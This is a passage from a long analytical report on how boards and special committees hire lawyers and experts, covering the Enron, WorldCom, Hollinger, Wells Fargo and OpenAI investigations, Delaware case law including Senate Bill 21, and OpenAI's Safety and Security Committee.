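The committee chooses a law firm, and the firm hires forensic accountants, which makes attorney–client privilege more likely to cover their work. The lawyers' most urgent job is to stop anyone from destroying evidence. They tell employees to keep their documents and ask the company's technicians to suspend automatic deletion and copy mailboxes, laptops and phones. Management has the most control over this step because the technicians work for it. At Marlow they report to the finance chief, so the committee's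 accountants would do better to make the copies themselves.

Lawyers generally read documents before they interview people, and they interview the main suspects last. They decide whom to interview and what to ask, subject to the committee's instructions. The company can order its employees to cooperate and dismiss those who refuse. It has no such power over former employees or customers, and the committee cannot subpoena them.

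The committee also decides what form the findings take. A written report gives the auditor and regulators something to check, but shareholders who sue the company may obtain it, and showing it to the SEC may waive privilege. Some committees ask their lawyers for an oral briefing instead.

Outsiders have some control over an investigation. The auditor can refuse to sign the next accounts until it is satisfied that the investigation was thorough. Prosecutors can ask the committee to put off interviews, and a committee that hopes for lenient treatment of the company will probably agree. The full board makes the final decisions about dismissals, repayments and disclosure, unless the mandate gives the committee more power.

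### Five cases

The investigations differed most in who conducted them and how widely they could look.

| Company | Start | Findings | Length | Law firm | Directors in charge | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron | October 28, 2001 | February 1, 2002 | 3 months | Wilmer, Cutler & Pickering | Three, with a chairman new to the board | Deals with partnerships that Enron employees managed |
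| WorldCom | July 21, 2002 | March 31, 2003 | 8 months | Wilmer, Cutler & Pickering | Three, all new to the board | Accounting, and anything else the committee chose |
| Hollinger | June 2003 | August 30, 2004 | 14 months | O'Melveny & Myers, and Richard Breeden's firm | Three | Alleged breaches of duty and other misconduct |
| Wells Fargo | September 2016 | April 10, 2017 | About 6 months | Shearman & Sterling | Four, including the board's chair and vice-chair | Sales practices in the retail bank |
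| OpenAI | December 8, 2023 | March 8, 2024 | 3 months | WilmerHale | Not named in the announcement | The removal of the chief executive |

Enron, an energy trading company, announced in October 2001 that it was taking a $544 million charge on dealings with a partnership that its finance chief, Andrew Fastow, had created and managed. Twelve days later, the board formed a committee to investigate. The committee's chairman, William Powers, was a law school dean who had joined the board "solely to investigate" such deals, according to a U.S. House hearing record.

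In *Report of Investigation*, Powers, Troubh and Winokur (2002) concluded that Fastow had made at least $30 million from the partnerships and a subordinate at least $10 million. They believed the deals had inflated Enron's earnings by almost $1 billion over five quarters. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had charged $5.7 million for advice on the partnerships, and management had told the board about Andersen's role. The directors therefore had some assurance from outside experts, but it came from a firm that had helped structure the deals.

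WorldCom, a telephone company, disclosed in June 2002 that it had treated $3.852 billion of ordinary expenses as assets. The SEC sued the next day, and the board formed its investigative committee almost four weeks later. The committee's counsel included a former head of enforcement at the SEC, and PricewaterhouseCoopers supplied the accountants, according to MCI (2003), as WorldCom had been renamed. Beresford, Katzenbach and Rogers (2003), in *Report of Investigation*, found more than $9 billion in false or unsupported entries and concluded that a few senior executives had directed them. They thought the board had not known about the fraud but was so passive and so reliant on the chief executive, Bernard Ebbers, and the finance chief, Scott Sullivan, that it had little chance of finding out.

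Board committees have the most freedom to ask questions after a company collapses, but by then few people are often willing to answer. Neither the Enron nor the WorldCom committee heard from the people who knew most. Fastow and two colleagues refused to discuss most or all of the Enron deals, and the committee never saw the partnerships' own records. At WorldCom, Ebbers, Sullivan and several others either declined to talk or were not interviewed because prosecutors had asked the committee not to. Beresford and his colleagues acknowledged that they did not know how much Ebbers and Sullivan had directed. Some of the records they needed were missing, and others lay in piles on a storeroom floor.

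The committee at Hollinger, a newspaper publisher, faced a harder test of its independence because it was investigating the people who controlled the company. Hollinger's chief executive, Conrad Black, and its chief operating officer, David Radler, were at the top of a chain of companies that by August 2004 held 68% of Hollinger's votes but only 18.2% of its equity. The committee interviewed more than 60 witnesses, read nearly 750,000 pages and met more than 40 times. *Report of Investigation* (Paris, Savage and Seitz, 2004) concluded that Black, Radler and their associates had taken more than $400 million in seven years, and that the cash equaled 95.2% of Hollinger's adjusted net income for 1997 to 2003.

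Hollinger's committee could act as well as report. It sued Black, Radler and others for $1.25 billion before finishing its report, and its work led Black to sign an agreement in November 2003 to restructure the company. In August 2005 prosecutors indicted Radler, who was cooperating with them, and one of the holding companies, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Hollinger Executives, Ravelston Company Accused of Self-Dealing* (2005).

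Hollinger already had an audit committee, which in September 2000 approved payments to Black's group from the sale of newspapers to a Canadian company. It had received a memo from an in-house lawyer that Paris's special committee later considered misleading. The special committee, which had its own lawyers, examined the same payments and reached very different conclusions. This must be partly because it knew something was wrong, but it also had advisers who did not work for Black.

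Wells Fargo's investigation followed $185 million in penalties for opening bank accounts and credit cards that customers had not asked for. The independent directors hired the law firm Shearman & Sterling, which conducted 100 interviews and searched more than 35 million documents, according to Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017). This figure isn't comparable with Hollinger's, because searching a document with software is different from reading it. When the findings came out, the board took back a further $28 million in pay from the former chief executive, John Stumpf, and $47 million from Carrie Tolstedt, who had run the retail bank. According to Wells Fargo (2017), that brought the total reduction in executives' pay to more than $180 million.

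### The review for OpenAI's board

OpenAI's investigation concerned the dismissal of its chief executive rather than a fraud. The board removed Sam Altman on November 17, 2023, and OpenAI decided to rehire him four days later. A special committee did not hire WilmerHale, the firm created when Wilmer, Cutler & Pickering merged with another firm, until December.

WilmerHale's lawyers interviewed dozens of people, reviewed more than 30,000 documents and briefed the committee several times, according to OpenAI. They found that a "breakdown in trust" between Altman and the previous board had led to his removal. They also found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but had acted hastily, without a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to answer their concerns. The lawyers concluded that his conduct "did not mandate removal". The committee recommended that the board endorse the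 rehiring, and Altman became a director again. The board also strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy and set up an anonymous hotline for employees.

When the previous board removed Altman, it stated publicly that he had not been consistently candid with it. WilmerHale concluded that this statement accurately described the board's reasons, but did not settle whether those reasons were correct. The firm also found that concerns about product safety or security had not prompted the dismissal. That finding is about the directors' motives, which lawyers can investigate by reading emails and interviewing people. It is not evidence about whether the products were safe, and OpenAI's announcement mentions no technical expert.

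The previous board had advisers, since WilmerHale interviewed them, but it did not use them to investigate thoroughly before it fired Altman. A proper inquiry in October might have persuaded the directors to keep him, or given them a case for firing him that employees and investors would have found harder to reject. But the inquiry would have been hard to keep secret from Altman while he was still running the company.

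### Why the lawyers arrived late

In the four older cases, the misconduct had gone on for years before the committee started work. Enron's false accounts went back about four years, to 1997, and WorldCom's false entries went back to 1999. Black and Radler's group had been taking money from Hollinger for about six years. Wells Fargo had dismissed 5,300 employees over five years for bad sales practices, and its board said it did not know this until the authorities announced the penalties, according to Fox Business' *Wells Claws Back $75 Million More From Ex-Executives*.

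This was partly because managers controlled what directors heard. The Wells Fargo investigators found that Tolstedt had withheld the number of dismissals from the board and "did not like to be challenged or hear negative information", as quoted in Canadian HR Reporter's *Wells Fargo board's report is too kind to itself*. The board could have hired a law firm at any time in those five years, but it would have needed a reason, and the number that might have provided one was held by the executive it concerned. A board analyst who had access to personnel records and thought to check could have counted the dismissals in an afternoon.

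WorldCom offers better evidence for permanent staff, because its own internal auditors uncovered the fraud. They began reviewing the company's capital spending within two months of Ebbers's resignation in April 2002, and persisted although Sullivan, the finance chief, and the company's controller discouraged them. The audit committee took the problem seriously once it learned of it and demanded prompt action. The expensive outside investigation came later and explained the fraud in much more depth. However, the fraud had lasted three years by the time the auditors found it, and they reported partly to Sullivan, who had directed the false entries. The case therefore also supports keeping internal auditors out of the finance chief's supervision.

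The five investigations suited lawyers and accountants, who are good at establishing what people knew and where money went. Beresford and his colleagues noted that the WorldCom fraud "did not involve WorldCom's network, its technology, or its engineering." A committee that wanted to know whether a scanner or an AI system was dangerous would need people to test it, and lawyers could at most organize the work. None of the five cases shows how well a board committee would manage such testing.

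Committees probably tend to act earlier than these examples suggest, because companies seldom publish reports on suspicions that proved groundless or on small problems that directors fixed quickly.

### Oversight that continued

Hollinger and WorldCom both came under longer-lasting oversight through the courts. In January 2004 the SEC obtained a court order requiring Hollinger to keep its special committee so that the committee could continue to investigate and recover money. If a change of control or anything else impaired the committee's authority, its counsel, Richard Breeden, would become a court-appointed monitor. Under the listing standards, whoever controls the board can still replace the directors who hired the investigators, and the order guarded against this. Hollinger consented to the order, but the protection came from the SEC's lawsuit against the company, not from the committee's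 power to hire its own counsel and experts.

A judge appointed Breeden as WorldCom's monitor in July 2002, before the board formed its committee. In *Restoring Trust*, Breeden set out a plan for governing the company, and WorldCom had to carry out every recommendation unless the court excused it. A board committee's recommendations are not binding in this way. Breeden was closer to a permanent overseer than any adviser hired by a committee, but he answered to the judge rather than the directors.

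OpenAI may offer an example of preventive use. The US House Oversight Committee (2026) wrote to Altman that it understood the new board had created an audit committee to review potential conflicts of interest involving directors and officers, including him. Fund directors do this kind of preventive review each year with their own lawyers. But the House committee also complained that OpenAI had disclosed no details, so outsiders cannot tell whether the audit committee has its own advisers or relies on OpenAI's staff.

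### Why the effects are hard to measure

Committee investigations often precede restated accounts, executives' departures and settlements with regulators. Boards are more likely to investigate when the problem is serious, so the investigations are not necessarily the cause of these outcomes.

Suppose that 200 companies discover errors in their accounts, 100 of them serious and 100 minor. The chief executive leaves at 70% of the companies with serious errors and 20% of those with minor errors, whether or not the board investigates. If boards investigate 80 of the serious cases and 20 of the minor ones, the chief executive will leave at 60% of the companies that investigated and 30% of those that did not. Investigations will seem to double the departure rate even though they had no effect on it.

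A comparison of penalties has a similar problem. A company whose board investigates thoroughly may also admit its faults, pay back money and dismiss the culprits, and regulators could be rewarding any of these. Or a board may investigate because its lawyers expect that doing so will get the company a lighter penalty.

The stock-option scandals of 2006 and 2007 are a more promising subject for research. Many companies had backdated options, falsely recording them as granted on an earlier day when the share price was lower, which made them worth more to the executives who received them. Many boards formed special committees to investigate. The misconduct was much the same from company to company, and suspicious grant dates were visible in public data even at companies where no committee had investigated. A researcher could therefore compare companies that investigated with companies that had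 equally suspicious grants but did not investigate.

Even then, the two groups would differ in ways that might not show up in the data. Some boards formed a committee because the SEC or a newspaper was already asking questions, and that attention alone could have led to departures. A count of companies that announced investigations would also leave out those that investigated privately and found nothing.

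### Whether the investigators were independent

Critics of these investigations often object first to who pays for them. A law firm that specializes in them depends on boards for future work, and boards are unlikely to hire a firm known for destroying its clients. Wilmer, Cutler & Pickering and its successor worked on three of the five cases here, so the market for the largest investigations may be quite small.

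The firm's record gives some reason to doubt this criticism. Powers and his colleagues wrote that Enron's board "failed, in our judgment, in its oversight duties". CNN (2002) broadcast that passage and their criticism of the company's chairman, Kenneth Lay. Beresford and his colleagues were almost as hard on WorldCom's board. A firm can also win work by being credible to regulators, who will discount a report from lawyers they regard as compliant. But both companies were bankrupt when the reports came out, and WorldCom had replaced all its directors, so the harsh findings are weak evidence of how the same lawyers would treat people who were going to stay in charge.

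By the time the findings were published, the main executives under scrutiny at Enron, WorldCom, Hollinger and Wells Fargo had lost their positions. OpenAI's chief executive was back at work before the review there began, and that review was the only one of the five to end with an expression of "full confidence" in the chief executive. He may have done nothing to justify dismissal, or investigators may be gentler with people who still have power, and five cases are too few to tell which. Hollinger is the best evidence against the second explanation, because its committee investigated a controlling shareholder who was still chief executive when it started.

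The choice of directors may matter more than the choice of law firm. Wells Fargo's committee consisted of the board's chair and vice-chair, the chair of its risk committee and one other director, according to a briefing paper of the California State Assembly. The board itself decided that the law firm, Shearman & Sterling, was independent of the bank. Bloxham (2017) complained in *Here's How Wells Fargo's Board Of Directors Just Failed Customers* that, with minor exceptions, the committee's report ignored the board's central role in the scandal. The report appeared two weeks before shareholders voted on whether to keep the directors, according to *One Take on the Report of the Independent Directors of Wells Fargo* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017). ISS, a firm that advises shareholders how to vote, had recommended voting against 12 of the 15 directors.

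In their defense, the directors published 110 pages of unflattering detail and took back $75 million from two former executives. These consequences were real and outsiders could verify them, but they fell on managers, while the criticism concerns the board. At Enron and WorldCom, where newcomers to the board chaired or filled the committee, the investigators did blame the directors. A board that wants an honest account of its own oversight should probably recruit someone who was not a director at the time to write it.

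### Narrow mandates and unpublished findings

A board can limit an investigation without interfering in it by defining the question narrowly. Enron's board did not ask its committee why the company went bankrupt, and Powers and his colleagues left out the company's foreign ventures, its broadband business and insiders' share sales. Five months later, the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002) examined the directors' conduct more broadly and listed "fiduciary failure" as its first finding.

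The narrow question was defensible in Enron's case because it let the committee finish in three months. A House committee held a hearing on the findings within days, and the Los Angeles Times' *Enron Schemes Reflect Culture, Report's Author Says* credited Powers with giving federal investigators "a road map". WorldCom's committee had an unlimited mandate and took eight months, but it still left the company's mergers and its relations with Wall Street analysts to the bankruptcy court's examiner. A narrow mandate does more harm when no one else will investigate the rest, which is more likely at a private company than at a bankrupt public one.

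Even directors who are willing to publish an investigation's findings may have reasons to withhold some of them. Thornburgh (2003), the WorldCom examiner, told senators that he had held back some findings because the authorities believed that publishing them might harm their own inquiries. Companies also worry about lawsuits, and witnesses may speak less freely if they expect their statements to be published.

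OpenAI published only a summary, and Fortune (2024) noted that it did not explain where the "loss of trust" came from. OpenAI's announcement mentions briefings and a summary but no written report, so a fuller report may not exist. Either way, readers cannot check the conclusions against the evidence, as they can with the hundreds of pages on Hollinger.

The lack of detail later became an issue in court. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, sued the company and Altman over its shift toward profit. Before the trial, he argued that the defendants would present a one-sided summary of WilmerHale's conclusions while limiting scrutiny of the review's scope and independence, PYMNTS reported. In March 2026 the judge agreed in part. *Pretrial Order No. 2* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) allowed OpenAI's witnesses to tell jurors that the company had consulted lawyers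 about the dismissal, but not that a prominent firm had conducted an independent investigation on which OpenAI relied. The judge reasoned that such testimony would require a "mini-trial" on the investigation, and she also excluded the board's resolutions and the press release.

Her order was about what jurors could fairly hear, and she did not find that WilmerHale had done poor work. OpenAI did not need the evidence, since the jury ruled in its favor on May 18, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). But the order shows a practical drawback of keeping an investigation private. A board can rely on its lawyers' conclusions in making its own decision, but it may not be able to use them to persuade others without letting those people examine how the lawyers reached them.

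## How courts judge a committee's choice of advisers

Shareholders who think a committee approved a bad deal can sue, and the judge may then ask who chose the committee's lawyers and bankers. These cases usually depend on Delaware law. According to *Use of Special Committees in Conflict Transactions* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2019), the vast majority of public companies are incorporated in Delaware, and many other jurisdictions look to its law for guidance. A company incorporated there follows Delaware's rules on directors' duties even if all its offices are in California. Federal law lets audit committees hire their own advisers, and Delaware court decisions give every kind of committee a reason to do so.

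### What a committee can gain

Delaware courts review most board decisions under the business judgment rule, which stops a judge from second-guessing directors who had no personal stake, informed themselves and acted in good faith. Shareholders rarely win under this rule, and judges often dismiss their suits before hearing any evidence.

Courts have traditionally been much stricter when a controlling shareholder is on both sides of a deal. The defendants must then prove "entire fairness", meaning that both the price and the process were fair. Walsh (1997) wrote for the Delaware Supreme Court in *Kahn v. Tremont Corp* that a "well functioning committee of independent directors" can shift the burden of proof to the shareholder who is suing. The law firm Potter Anderson says an effective committee may restore the business judgment rule if there is no controlling shareholder but most directors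 have a conflict.

A committee can gain even more if it persuades a court to end a lawsuit. Quimbee's *Zapata Corp. v. Maldonado* recounts how William Maldonado sued ten officers and directors of Zapata Corporation on the company's behalf. He did not ask the board to bring the case, because every director was a defendant. The board later appointed two new outside directors as a committee to investigate, and the committee decided that the suit should end.

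In 1981 the Delaware Supreme Court allowed special litigation committees to seek dismissal of shareholders' derivative suits, subject to a two-step test, which LexPlug's *Zapata Corp. v. Maldonado* summarizes. The company must first prove that the committee was independent, acted in good faith and investigated reasonably. The judge may then decide independently whether dismissal is best for the company. The court set no rule about advisers, but it said the committee's motion should include "a thorough written record of the investigation", a passage *Kaplan v. Wyatt* quotes. Lawyers usually produce most of that record, so a committee that hires the defendants' regular firm makes its motion easy to attack.

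Good lawyers cannot make up for a committee member's conflict of interest. In January 2026 a Delaware judge refused to dismiss a suit against directors of Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, although a committee had investigated and recommended dismissal. One of the committee's two members had connections to a defendant that raised a material question about his independence, according to A&O Shearman's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Denies Special Litigation Committee's Motion To Terminate*.

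### Advisers chosen by the other side

*Kahn v. Tremont* shows most clearly how a committee can lose its legal advantage through its choice of advisers. The plaintiff said the investor Harold Simmons effectively controlled three companies. A Simmons family trust owned 90% of Valhi, which owned most of NL, a chemical maker, and 44% of Tremont, a titanium producer. In 1991 Valhi wanted to sell 7.8 million NL shares by the end of the year, partly to save $11.8 million in tax. Two outside investors declined, and the investment bank Salomon Brothers warned that private buyers would want a discount of at least 20% to market price. Valhi then offered the shares to Tremont, which had $100 million to invest.

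Tremont's board appointed a special committee of three outside directors, all of whom had done business with Simmons or his companies. The committee's chairman, Avy Stein, had earned $10,000 a month and $325,000 in bonuses as a consultant to NL. The other two members let him choose the advisers. He recommended a bank he was affiliated with, whose parent had earned substantial fees from Simmons's companies. Tremont's chief executive, who also ran NL, signed the bank's contract. The general counsel of both companies recommended the committee's lawyer and checked him for conflicts. The lawyer had advised a special committee of NL on a proposed merger with Valhi.

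The committee did bargain with Valhi, which first asked for $14.50 a share. Stein got the price down to $11.75, about 8% below the day's closing price of $12.75, and obtained rights that would make the shares easier to resell. A 20% discount would have meant a price of $10.20, or about $12 million less in total, but Stein did not raise one when he met Valhi's president to discuss how hard the shares would be to resell. Stein was also the only committee member who attended the sessions at which the advisers reviewed what NL and Valhi had presented.

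The trial judge remarked that Stein's choice of advisers was not reassuring, but still put the burden of proof on the shareholder and found the deal fair. The Supreme Court reversed because the committee had not worked in an independent or informed way, and ordered a new ruling on fairness with the burden on the defendants. It did not find that the price was unfair. The committee's failings went beyond its advisers, so the case does not show that a badly chosen bank alone would have led to reversal.

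### Good advisers with the wrong question

The special committee in *In re Southern Peru Copper Corp.* (2011) had advisers with much better credentials. Grupo México, which owned about 54% of the mining company Southern Peru, proposed that Southern Peru buy Grupo México's stake in a private company, Minera México, for about $3.1 billion in shares. The committee hired a leading law firm, a mining consultant and the bank Goldman Sachs.

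The board had told the committee only to "evaluate" the proposal. Goldman's early analyses valued Minera México well below the asking price. The committee and its bank then looked for ways to justify the price instead of walking away or seeking a different deal. For instance, they assumed that Southern Peru's shares were worth less than their market price. The judge, Leo Strine, thought the committee had a "controlled mindset", considering only what the controlling shareholder wanted. He ordered Grupo México's subsidiary to pay more than $2 billion in damages, including interest, and the Delaware Supreme Court upheld the award in 2012.

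Southern Peru's committee had money and experts who had noticed the problem, but it lacked a clear mandate to negotiate or pursue alternatives, and it did not use its bargaining power. A right to hire advisers could have the same weakness on technical questions. If a board asks engineers only how to launch a product safely, they may never advise it on whether to launch at all.

### Free choice of advisers as a condition

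In 2014 the Delaware Supreme Court made a committee's power to choose its advisers an explicit condition for lighter review. The case involved a shareholder with 43.4% of M&F Worldwide who offered to buy out the others. According to Richards, Layton & Finger's *Kahn v. M&F Worldwide Corp* (2014), the shareholder committed from the start not to proceed without the approval of both a special committee and a majority of the other shareholders.

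The court held that the business judgment rule would apply to such a buyout if it met six conditions, quoted in Clifford Chance's *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms That the Business Judgment Rule Applies* (2014). The buyer must condition the deal on both approvals, and the minority's vote must be informed and free of coercion. The committee must be independent, negotiate with care, and be "empowered to freely select its own advisors and to say no definitively".

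The decision, usually called MFW, gave controlling shareholders a reason to want the committee to choose its own advisers. If they interfered, they risked having to prove at trial that the deal was fair.

### What Senate Bill 21 changed

In 2024 the Delaware Supreme Court ruled in a case about Match Group, a dating company, that controlling shareholders also needed both MFW protections to get lighter review of other conflicted deals. Klehr Harrison's *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Validity of Amendments to Section 144* (2026) describes companies' uncertainty after such decisions. In March 2025 the state legislature responded with Senate Bill 21, which rewrote section 144 of Delaware's corporation law. The new section offers a "safe harbor", a set of steps that protects a deal from challenges based on a conflict of interest. The table shows the steps in the Delaware State Senate's *Senate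 Substitute No. 1 for Senate Bill No. 21* (2025).

| Deal | Approval by directors | Vote of disinterested shareholders |
|---|---|---|
| With a director or officer | A majority of the disinterested directors on the board or a committee; a committee is necessary only if most directors have a conflict | An alternative to approval by directors |
| With a controlling shareholder, except a buyout of the others | A committee with power to negotiate and reject the deal | An alternative to approval by the committee |
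| Buyout of the other shareholders by a controlling shareholder | The same kind of committee | Also necessary |

Where the law requires a committee, it must have at least two members, and the board must have determined that each is disinterested. The directors must know the material facts about the conflict and act "in good faith and without gross negligence". Defendants who do not follow these steps can still try to prove that the deal was fair.

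Section 144 does not mention advisers. For deals with a controlling shareholder, it keeps MFW's requirement that the committee be able to say no, but not the requirement that it be free to select its own advisers. The choice of advisers can still matter because, according to the bill's synopsis, the law does not displace the basic duties of directors described in MFW and a similar case. But a shareholder who relies on that choice to defeat the safe harbor must now show that it contributed to bad faith or gross negligence, which is harder than what Kahn had to show in *Tremont*.

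The law also makes directors' independence harder to challenge. If a listed company's board has found that a director meets the stock exchange's test of independence, courts must presume that the director is disinterested unless there are "substantial and particularized facts" to the contrary. Public investors who opposed the bill argued in *SB 21 Amendments Explainer Pension Funds and Other Public Investors* that the presumption would make it "virtually impossible" to show that a director lacked independence. The presumption does not apply to directors of unlisted companies.

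### The first rulings on the new law

On February 27, 2026, the Delaware Supreme Court upheld Senate Bill 21. According to Reed Smith's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB 21*, it ruled that the law did not unconstitutionally take away shareholders' existing claims or the powers of the Court of Chancery, which hears Delaware's company disputes. In June, Vice Chancellor Lori Will of the Court of Chancery read the new presumption broadly in *Ayers v. Foley*. *New Day, New Rules* (Micheletti, Parker and Rosenello, 2026) notes that she also applied it outside the safe harbors.

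Will (2026), in *Dodiya v. Franklin*, then considered a committee's choice of bank. Whole Earth Brands, a sweetener maker, had received a takeover offer from a firm owned by Martin Franklin, the father of Whole Earth's chief executive. Whole Earth's special committee hired the bank Jefferies. A month earlier, Jefferies had coordinated a $550 million share offering for another of Franklin's companies, and it was still advising that company on a $1.85 billion acquisition. Jefferies gave the board a memo on its past work for Franklin's businesses but left out the acquisition.

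Will was deciding whether to dismiss the suit, so she took the shareholder's account as true. She held that hiring Jefferies did not suggest bad faith, because a bank's earlier dealings with the other side do not by themselves create a disabling conflict. The shareholder also had not shown that the committee knew about the omission and ignored it. On these facts, a committee can hire a bank that works for the buyer without exposing its members to personal liability.

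The deal still lost its safe harbor for the time being, for a different reason. The chief executive had leaked confidential documents to his father's firm and refused to promise in writing not to do it again. The board later sent him papers about the sale and let him attend a meeting where the committee reported on the offer. Will found that this could amount to gross negligence. The audit committee had hired a law firm to investigate the leak, but the firm never interviewed him or collected his documents.

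Even so, Will dismissed the claims against five of the seven directors. Whole Earth's certificate of incorporation, like those of many Delaware companies, protects directors from paying damages for mere carelessness. Will let the claims continue against the chief executive and against a committee member who had secretly negotiated a $1.4 million consulting contract.

Other recent cases also favored committee members. A&O Shearman's *Chancery Ruling on Non-Independent Director Liability* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the Court of Chancery dismissed claims against a special committee at Liberty Media but let those against other directors and executives continue. In July, in *Drakes Landing Associates L.P. vs Tilden Park Capital Management L.P* (2026), the court dismissed a suit against the special committee of a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a public purpose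 as well as shareholders' interests. The court relied on a separate safe harbor for such companies in section 365(b).

### Protection for directors who rely on experts

Under section 141(e) of Delaware's corporation law, individual directors are "fully protected" when they rely in good faith on advice from someone outside the company, if they reasonably believe the subject is within that person's expertise and if the person was selected with reasonable care. Marlow's directors could not use this defense if they relied on an accountant's opinion about whether a scanner's radiation was safe.

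Section 141(e) also protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records, officers and employees and, McGrane notes, on what a board committee tells them. Directors can often get the same protection from a briefing by management as from outside advice, so the provision gives them less reason to hire outsiders than it may seem to. It favors outside advice mainly when directors have grounds to doubt the managers, since relying on a briefing they distrust would not be in good faith.

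The Delaware Supreme Court's *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985) shows the limits of relying on management. The board of Trans Union, a railcar-leasing company, approved its sale after a meeting of about two hours. The directors relied mainly on a 20-minute talk by the chief executive, who had not read the merger agreement. They had no study of the company's value. The court found them grossly negligent and did not accept the talk as a report they could safely rely on. It also said the law did not require an outside valuation. After the case, boards still had good reason to buy a "fairness opinion", a bank's letter stating that a price is fair.

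### When advice becomes legal cover

Directors can also use an expert to protect themselves without learning much. Disney's board hired Michael Ovitz as president in 1995 under a contract that Graef Crystal, a pay expert, had helped assess. Ovitz left after 14 months with about $140 million. Crystal later said he wished he had calculated what it would cost to dismiss Ovitz early. In *Brehm v. Eisner* (2000), the Delaware Supreme Court held that the directors could still rely on Crystal's advice. Shareholders could overcome this defense by showing, for example, that the board had not actually relied on the expert, had chosen him carelessly, or had missed an issue so obvious that no advice could excuse the failure.

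Similarly, in *Dodiya*, Jefferies' final analysis put the midpoint of Whole Earth's value at $7.80 a share, and the committee accepted $4.875, or 62.5% of that. Will counted the hiring of a professional adviser among the facts that weighed against bad faith, even though the bank's own figures cast doubt on the deal. The price may still have been reasonable, since it was 56% above the market price before the first offer and none of the seven other interested parties made a bid.

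Hiring an expert can also increase directors' legal risk. Under Delaware law, directors act in bad faith if they intentionally fail to act when they know they have a duty to. If a physicist tells Marlow's product safety committee in writing that a scanner sometimes gives patients too much radiation, the directors can no longer claim that they did not know. Shareholders with a proper purpose can also demand the minutes of committee meetings and the materials the committee received for its decisions, though privilege may protect legal advice. A nervous committee might therefore ask for an oral report, or not ask at all. But avoiding records is also risky. When Whole Earth's committee kept minutes of only two of its 20 meetings, Will ordered the company to produce informal documents about the rest.

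Delaware law probably leads boards and their committees to hire more advisers, especially banks and lawyers for large deals. It has much less effect on the quality of the advice. Judges can tell from contracts and emails who picked an adviser, but they are reluctant to judge the advice itself. They do sometimes punish a hidden conflict of interest. In *RBC Capital Markets v. Jervis* (2015), the Delaware Supreme Court affirmed that a board had breached its duty of care by failing to uncover its bank's conflict, and upheld an award of about $76 million against the bank.

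### Whether directors must hire experts to oversee a company

None of the leading Delaware decisions on oversight has held directors liable for failing to hire experts. These decisions concern harm that a board failed to prevent rather than a deal it approved. The standard comes from *Caremark* (1996), a case about a health care company that had paid about $250 million over alleged illegal payments to doctors. The court wrote that directors must try in good faith to have a system that brings them important information. McGrane explains that the system's sophistication is a matter of business judgment, and that directors may weigh its cost against the losses it could prevent. Later decisions made clear that shareholders must show bad faith, which is harder to prove than gross negligence.

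*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) came closer to requiring expertise. Three people died in a listeria outbreak linked to Blue Bell Creameries' ice cream. The Delaware Supreme Court let a suit against the directors go ahead because, according to the complaint, the board had no committee on food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no procedure for managers to report on it. The directors replied that Blue Bell had safety manuals and had sometimes commissioned audits from outside experts. The court did not think this was enough, because it did not show that the board itself was monitoring food safety or regularly getting information from the experts' work.

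In 2021 the Court of Chancery applied *Marchand* to Boeing, after two crashes of its 737 MAX airliner killed 346 people. The complaint alleged that no board committee was responsible for airplane safety and that the directors relied on whatever managers chose to tell them. After the first crash, the board decided to delay its own investigation. The judge let the suit continue both because the board allegedly had no system for monitoring safety and because it allegedly ignored the warning of the first crash. Of the three oversight cases, this one comes closest to faulting directors for not bringing in outside help, but the ruling concerned the board's lack of effort rather than its lack of advisers.

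*Marchand* and the Boeing ruling decided only whether the suits could go ahead, not whether the directors were liable. Boeing's directors settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid. Under the settlement, the company also agreed to add a director with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety, and to appoint an ombudsperson to hear employees' safety concerns.

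## What AI developers' board safety committees have and use

OpenAI's board already includes AI specialists, whereas Boeing agreed to add a director with relevant technical experience only when it settled a lawsuit over two crashes. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can also stop the company from releasing a model, a power the listing standards do not give any audit committee. Much less is known about who advises the SSC. In September 2026, critics looked for signs that it had a staff and found none.

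### From an internal panel to an independent committee

OpenAI's board formed the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) on May 28, 2024, less than three months after WilmerHale finished its review of Sam Altman's dismissal. Its members were four directors, including Altman, and five employees who led research, safety or security work (OpenAI, 2024), so six of the nine worked for the company. The committee had 90 days to evaluate OpenAI's safeguards and recommend changes to the full board.

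In the announcement, OpenAI also promised to "retain and consult with" outside experts, including Rob Joyce and John Carlin, two former cybersecurity officials. The company would hire them rather than the committee, and Joyce was already advising OpenAI on security. An audit committee could have picked its own experts and set their fees. The difference probably mattered little at this stage, because the chief executive and the people whose work was under review sat on the committee, so any advisers it hired would still not have had an independent client.

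In September, the SSC became an "independent Board oversight committee" with four members, according to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). Its chair is Zico Kolter, who runs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Along with the full board, the committee could delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with safety concerns.

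The company's leaders would brief the committee on safety tests before major releases, and the company's safety and security teams would meet with it regularly. The committee would get all of this information from people who work for management. The update's section on outside organizations covers the company's own partnerships, such as one with Los Alamos National Laboratory. The update does not mention advisers or staff for the committee.

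The committee may still have a right to advisers. The board set out the committee's authority in a written resolution dated September 15, 2024, the day before the update. OpenAI has not published the resolution, but it could contain a clause on advisers, as many charters do.

### What the California agreement gives the committee

In October 2025, OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC. The nonprofit that had controlled the business, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the sole right to appoint the corporation's directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, could have opposed the change but agreed not to in return for commitments. The California Attorney General (2025) recorded them in a memorandum dated October 27, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025)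 describes a similar set.

Paragraph 9 of the California agreement makes the SSC a committee of the Foundation, not of the company. The SSC keeps the powers in the September 2024 resolution, including oversight of safety processes in "model development and deployment". The Foundation and the company must also sign a contract that gives the SSC "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.

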